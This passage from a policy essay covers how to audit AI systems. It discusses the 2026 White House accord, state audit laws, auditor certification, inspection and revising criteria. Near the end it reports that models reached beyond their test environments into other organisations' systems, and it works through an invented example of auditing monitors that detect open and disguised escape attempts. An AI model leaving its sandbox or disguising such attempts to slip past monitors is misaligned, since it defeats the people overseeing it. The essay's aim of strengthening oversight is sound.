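Choosing the criteria in advance matters even more here, because if there were 20 to choose from afterwards, the company could probably find one that the tool passes, and critics could probably find one that the tool fails. It also helps if each criterion comes from outside the audit team, such as from a law, a published standard or the people whom the system affects. EY wrote that its professional standards prohibit it from developing its own criteria. Auditors under such a rule could still write this kind of report,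 because the employer and the applicants' group could supply both criteria and the auditors could check whether they are suitable.

An employer may want a single answer. If a law or contract specifies criterion A, the auditors should give a positive opinion on A and print the result for B beside it. If nothing determines which criterion applies, they should give a separate opinion on each and no opinion on whether the tool is "fair". An overall opinion of "positive with comments" would be a poor compromise, because the vendor could advertise "positive" and leave the 12-point gap in an appendix. The contract should require anyone who quotes one result to quote the other.

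If the employer had no skills test, the auditors should keep criterion B in the report and explain in a disclaimer what evidence was missing. If they dropped it, readers would see a clean pass and no sign that anyone had asked about qualified women.

The last step works only if someone is responsible for noticing the changes. Brundage and colleagues propose checking the parts of a system that change faster more often, and withdrawing findings automatically once a key assumption fails. The vendor of the ranking tool could be required to report every new version, and the employer could recalculate both results each quarter. If the vendor replaced the model in March, the auditors would mark their opinion as lapsed until they had tested the new model.

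## What regulators can do while standards are unsettled

By December 2026, outside audits of the most capable AI systems were a public commitment in Washington and a legal requirement in Illinois, but there were no agreed criteria for them.

### Auditors in December, standards in January

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should set up for frontier models:

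1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended. They should also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls operate and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

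The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but the administration announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

The accord had no dates until early December, when the companies agreed some with the government's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

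| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | To set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor and publish a dated plan for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | To adopt minimum standards for those controls and, if possible, have a committee of independent directors meet to review compliance |

The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before their own minimum standards are due, and nothing fixes when the auditors must finish.

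The one advantage of hiring the auditor first is that it can point out requirements in a draft standard that nobody could test. But an auditor that helps write the standard will later judge its own advice, and the contract may fix the fee before anyone knows how much testing the standard requires. An accounting firm bound by ISAE 3000 could do preparatory work in December, but it could hardly agree to give an opinion on standards that don't exist yet.

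The companies will also set their own standards, so an auditor will learn whether a company does what it set out to do, much as EY learned whether Facebook met its own 72-hour limit for complaints. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to establish common standards, which would at least make their audits comparable. Those standards could still be lax, since the companies would be writing them for themselves.

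### Who counts as independent

Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. The accord does leave these points undefined, though Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules on who may do audits.

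AI companies have started to fill the gap in standards themselves. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It requires evaluators, among other things, to understand how evaluations go wrong and to hold no equity in the company.

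OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research, and presented them as fulfilling the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds that claim plausible and praises the choice of assessors, but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to evaluators in September. The accord sets no level of access, so a company can meet it with much less than it promised elsewhere.

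Evaluators have proposed a stricter test in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people and published eleven days before the accord. Under the letter's conditions, a frontier company should not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. Evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose their methods, their access and the terms of the work.

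These conditions are specific enough to exclude some auditors. Accenture and Anthropic announced a partnership in December 2025 to bring Anthropic's models to business customers, so Accenture would probably fail the condition on other business. The partnership doesn't show that Accenture's work will be poor, but readers should know about it before relying on the result.

The letter also asks companies to embed several organisations and let them publish their disagreements. If METR examines both Anthropic and OpenAI, its findings should be easier to compare, but any fault its methods miss could go unnoticed at both. A second evaluator with different methods would reduce that risk.

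### Three states and the European Union

The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* summarises the 2026 state measures. The coalition campaigns for such laws and gave advice or evidence on the Illinois and California measures.

| Measure | What it does about audits | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, with rules on access, keeping records and publication | A common standard of safety, since each developer writes its own framework for managing catastrophic risks |
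| California SB 813 | Tells a state agency to convene working groups on standards and procedures for auditors | The standards |
| Virginia HB 797 | Tells a legislative commission to study the licensing of auditors and recommend legislation | The licensing law, which legislators may consider in early 2027 |

California has also passed AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors, so an auditor could be registered before the working groups have agreed on how to do an audit.

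Illinois has gone furthest, but its law shares a weakness with the accord. If auditors judge developers against their own frameworks, a developer that promises less will pass more easily. Publishing both the frameworks and the verdicts helps, because readers can then compare what each developer promised.

State lawmakers often start from the voluntary AI risk management framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023. It is useful for deciding what a company should consider. But it includes guidance to measure risks without defining an acceptable result, so an auditor can't use it alone to pass or fail a model.

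The European Union has chosen to wait for standards. Under its AI Act, companies that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to meet the corresponding legal duty. The Commission originally asked European standards bodies to write these standards by April 2025, but they missed that deadline. According to the National Law Review, the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

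The delay means that job applicants in Europe will wait 16 months longer for protections that legislators agreed on in 2024, but it also makes companies less likely to spend money complying with a guess about what the standards will require.

The Act as adopted in 2024 treats some biometric systems differently. A company may assess its own system if a harmonised standard exists and the company follows it in full, but if there is no standard, an outside body must assess it. This has some logic, since the outside body's judgement replaces the missing standard, but it also means that outside bodies must make these assessments when they have the least guidance.

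### Prescribing a metric, an outcome or disclosure

A regulator can prescribe a metric before standards settle, as New York did for hiring tools. The prescribed metric made the audits easy to check, but it also wrote an unrealistic cut-off, the median score, into the rules.

This approach suits properties that people already know how to measure, but few properties of frontier models qualify. Even on a reading test, the American and British institutes got different scores for the same model, so a regulator that prescribed the test would have to prescribe the instructions too.

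Alternatively, the regulator can set an outcome and leave the method to the auditors, but this seems safe only if someone else can later check their findings. The EU requires large platforms' measures against systemic risks to be "reasonable, proportionate and effective", and the accord's auditors are to assess whether controls are "working". In the first EU round, most auditors judged effectiveness by checking that a process existed. Gujarat's pollution limits were also outcomes, but a second team could check an auditor's reading by measuring the same chimney with the same instruments.

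Before setting any pass mark, the regulator can also require auditors to disclose their criteria, methods and raw results. The EU's published reports let outsiders see how differently the platforms had defined an accessible setting. A regulator could learn of such differences within weeks of publication, at almost no cost.

Few employers in New York published anything, which shows how disclosure can fail. Regulators should therefore require every audited company to file its report with them, even if the company dislikes the report or ended the audit early.

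Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything because some safety information could help malicious actors and details of computing power or training are commercially sensitive. These are good reasons to keep some evidence confidential, but weaker reasons to hide the criterion. The statement "The monitor caught 270 of 300 staged attempts" contains no information about how to evade the monitor. The attempts should stay secret, partly so that the company can't train its systems to recognise them.

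### Certifying auditors

Certification applies to the auditor rather than the audit. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK government plans to bring together a consortium that will start with a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, as groundwork for professional certification. This order makes sense while the underlying standards are unfinished, but agreeing to a code of ethics doesn't show that an auditor can find faults.

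A regulator could test candidate auditors on systems whose faults are already known. Suppose it gives each candidate ten faulty systems and ten sound ones. To qualify, a candidate must find at least eight faults and wrongly flag no more than two sound systems. A good auditor, who finds 80 per cent of faults and wrongly flags 10 per cent of sound systems, would pass only 63 per cent of the time. With 20 systems of each kind, and a pass mark of at least 14 faults found and no more than four false alarms, the same auditor would pass 87 per cent of the time. An auditor who finds only half the faults, but raises false alarms at the same rate, would pass either test about one time in 20.

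The larger test may take too much work if the faults are subtle. The British investigators who looked for concealed abilities spent 240 person-hours on five models. At that pace, 40 systems would take one person about a year. The regulator could test auditors on simple faults before admitting them, such as a ranking tool that marks down women's names, and add harder faults over several years of their work. It would need new faults for each test, since candidates would soon learn the old ones.

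An entry test also measures only the people who take it. A firm could send its best team to the test and a different team to the client, so the certificate should name the people who were tested.

A licensing requirement could do harm if it barred auditors whom companies had not invited. Gender Shades, the outside audit of face recognition described earlier, might never have been licensed, and companies would have had a new reason to dismiss its results. A licensing law could avoid this by covering only audits that fulfil a legal duty.

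### Inspecting the audits

The Enron scandal is evidence that reputation isn't enough to discipline financial auditors. Arthur Andersen had a great deal to lose, but it approved the energy company's accounts anyway. The Transparency Coalition cites the firm's later collapse to argue that reputation does discipline auditors, but the case supports that argument less well. In 2002, Congress responded to the scandal by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the work of audit firms.

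The board's staff reported that in 46 per cent of the audits they inspected in 2023, and 39 per cent in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Inspectors choose many audits because they are risky, so these figures overstate the problem across all audits. Even so, the rates are high for a profession with the detailed standards and decades of experience that AI auditors lack.

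Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI. One objection is that inspectors also need standards to inspect against. They do for some questions, such as whether 300 staged attacks were enough. But they can check other things today:

- whether the working papers contain the evidence that the report claims
- whether a second calculation from the same records gives the same number
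- whether the auditor relied on a manager's statement without disclosing it
- whether the company asked the auditor to drop a test

These checks would have exposed the New York auditor who used random scores. They would also have forced EY to explain its favourable conclusion on YouTube's incomplete advertising archive.

An inspector could also repeat a random share of the tests in each audit, as suggested earlier for large platforms. The inspector would need funding that the companies can't withdraw and staff who can do the tests. Hiring those staff may be the hardest problem for a public body, because they are scarce and the companies can pay them more.

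### Who has to act on a finding

Even a correct audit may change nothing. In *AI auditing* (2024), Birhane, Steed and colleagues compared audits by academics, journalists, civil society groups, regulators, law firms and consultants. They found that only some led to the accountability the auditors wanted, and they linked this to the design of the audits and the institutions around them.

Gender Shades is one of the clearest successes. It published the error rates of three companies' software for guessing a person's sex from a photograph. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that all three had improved. Their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, had error rates of 31.4 and 22.5 per cent for the same group.

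The comparison suggests that being named mattered, though companies were not randomly assigned to the two groups. The named companies may also have tuned their software to a test they knew. A regulator who repeats an audit should therefore use new photographs as well as the originals.

A bad report could get a factory in Gujarat closed, whereas X could reject its auditor's recommendations and hire another firm. The accord looks more like X's situation, because the board committee can order a repair but nobody outside the company can.

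A public promise has some legal force in the United States, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public about their own practices. Duball notes that Trump omitted the commission when listing agencies that could respond to misuse of AI. The commission would also struggle to prove that a company broke a promise to hire "an external auditor" if nobody has defined the term, because almost any contract would fulfill the promise.

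Even without agreement on what "safe" means, Illinois and any state that follows it could require developers to respond to each unfavourable finding within 30 days. The developer would have to fix the fault, dispute the finding with evidence or explain publicly why it accepts the risk. The auditor would then test any repair.

### From a first round to a revised criterion

The following example shows how poor first audits could still improve the rules. Three of the accord's signatories have disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. Mascellino reports that Anthropic alone has described four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without permission. Suppose a regulator starts with this provisional criterion: "The developer's monitoring detects a model's attempts to leave its test environment." The regulator sets no pass mark in the first year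 but requires every auditor to disclose the method and the counts.

The results in this invented example cover six developers:

| Developer | What the auditor did | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | Checked the monitor's alerts against staff reports on those alerts | 100% detected |
| D | Staged 20 open attempts, such as a direct connection to an outside address | 19 of 20 detected |
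| E | Staged 10 open attempts and 10 disguised as routine software updates | 13 of 20 detected |
| F | Read the monitoring policy | "Positive" |

A, B and C could not have scored less than 100 per cent, because their audits drew on the monitor's alerts, which include only attempts that the monitor noticed. A league table would still put them at the top and E at the bottom, although E's audit is the most informative. By comparing the methods, the regulator learns that auditors must stage attempts themselves.

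The regulator then has a second team repeat the audits of D and E with 20 attempts of each kind. D's monitor detects 19 open attempts and 8 disguised ones, and E's detects 19 and 7. The two monitors are about equally good, and D looked much better only because its first auditor tried nothing difficult. The revised criterion therefore has to make auditors report results for open and disguised attempts separately.

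The next step is a known-fault trial, in which the regulator builds a monitor that ignores all traffic to one address and asks ten audit teams to examine it. If six teams find the gap, the regulator can study what they did and require all auditors to do the same.

The regulator now has to set a pass mark. Suppose it wants 95 per cent confidence that a monitor catches at least nine in ten attempts of a given kind. With 100 staged attempts, the auditor can allow at most four misses, but a monitor whose true catch rate is 95 per cent would then fail more than half the time. With 300 attempts and up to 21 misses allowed, the same monitor would pass about 19 times in 20. The larger test is therefore worth running if a script can stage most of the attempts. The attempts also have to differ in substance, because repeating one method 300 times would test only whether the monitor catches that method.

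The revised criterion might read, "The monitor alerts a person within one hour to at least 279 of 300 open attempts, drawn from a set the developer has not seen." A second criterion is needed because a monitor that flagged every action would pass the first. The auditor could also run 10,000 ordinary actions and fail a monitor that flags more than 50.

Disguised attempts are harder to regulate. The monitors caught fewer than half of them, so the same pass mark would fail the only two developers that were tested properly. The regulator could require any developer below the pass mark to use a second safeguard, such as cutting the test environment off from the internet. This would be better than only requiring developers to publish their results and leaving out the pass mark for another year, which would be too generous because these are the attempts by a capable model that are most likely to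 go undetected.

### How soon to fix the rules

The main risk of acting early is that a temporary rule becomes permanent. The four-fifths rule was a rule of thumb, yet it lasted 48 years in federal guidelines. Once a number is official, companies build products around it and auditors build software to compute it, so both have reasons to resist a better one.

Unsettled standards are a bigger problem for frontier AI. Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. A criterion that works on this year's models may not work on next year's, which could meet it easily without being any safer.

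While regulators wait for standards to settle, people bear the harm and regulators learn little. Discussion alone could not have revealed that auditors would copy the text of the EU's law into the space for criteria. California's working groups will probably write better standards if they have read the accord's first audits, and those audits will be more useful if the auditors have to publish what they did.

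Regulators can safely impose a duty now to disclose criteria, file every report and keep the evidence. This duty is unlikely to become obsolete, because any later standard will need the same information. Pass marks are more likely to be wrong, so they should come later and expire on a fixed date, perhaps after two years, unless the regulator gives reasons for renewing them. Systems can be retested more often than the pass marks are revised. Desai describes a joint scheme by the American accountants' institute and AIUC, a certification company, in which testers re-examine AI agents every quarter.

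If criteria change often, a developer that redesigns its monitor for each new criterion has less time to improve it, and readers can't tell whether a better result reflects a safer system or an easier test. The burden would be greatest for smaller companies, as Desai warns about assurance in general. For a year after each change, auditors could report results under both the old and the new criterion.

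If an auditor keeps the raw results, including which of 300 attempts the monitor missed and how long each alert took, a regulator that later shortens the time limit for alerts from one hour to ten minutes can recalculate last year's result without the expense of repeating the audit. The accord's signatories could require these records in the contracts they sign in December and add a clause that reopens the scope and the fee once the January standards exist.
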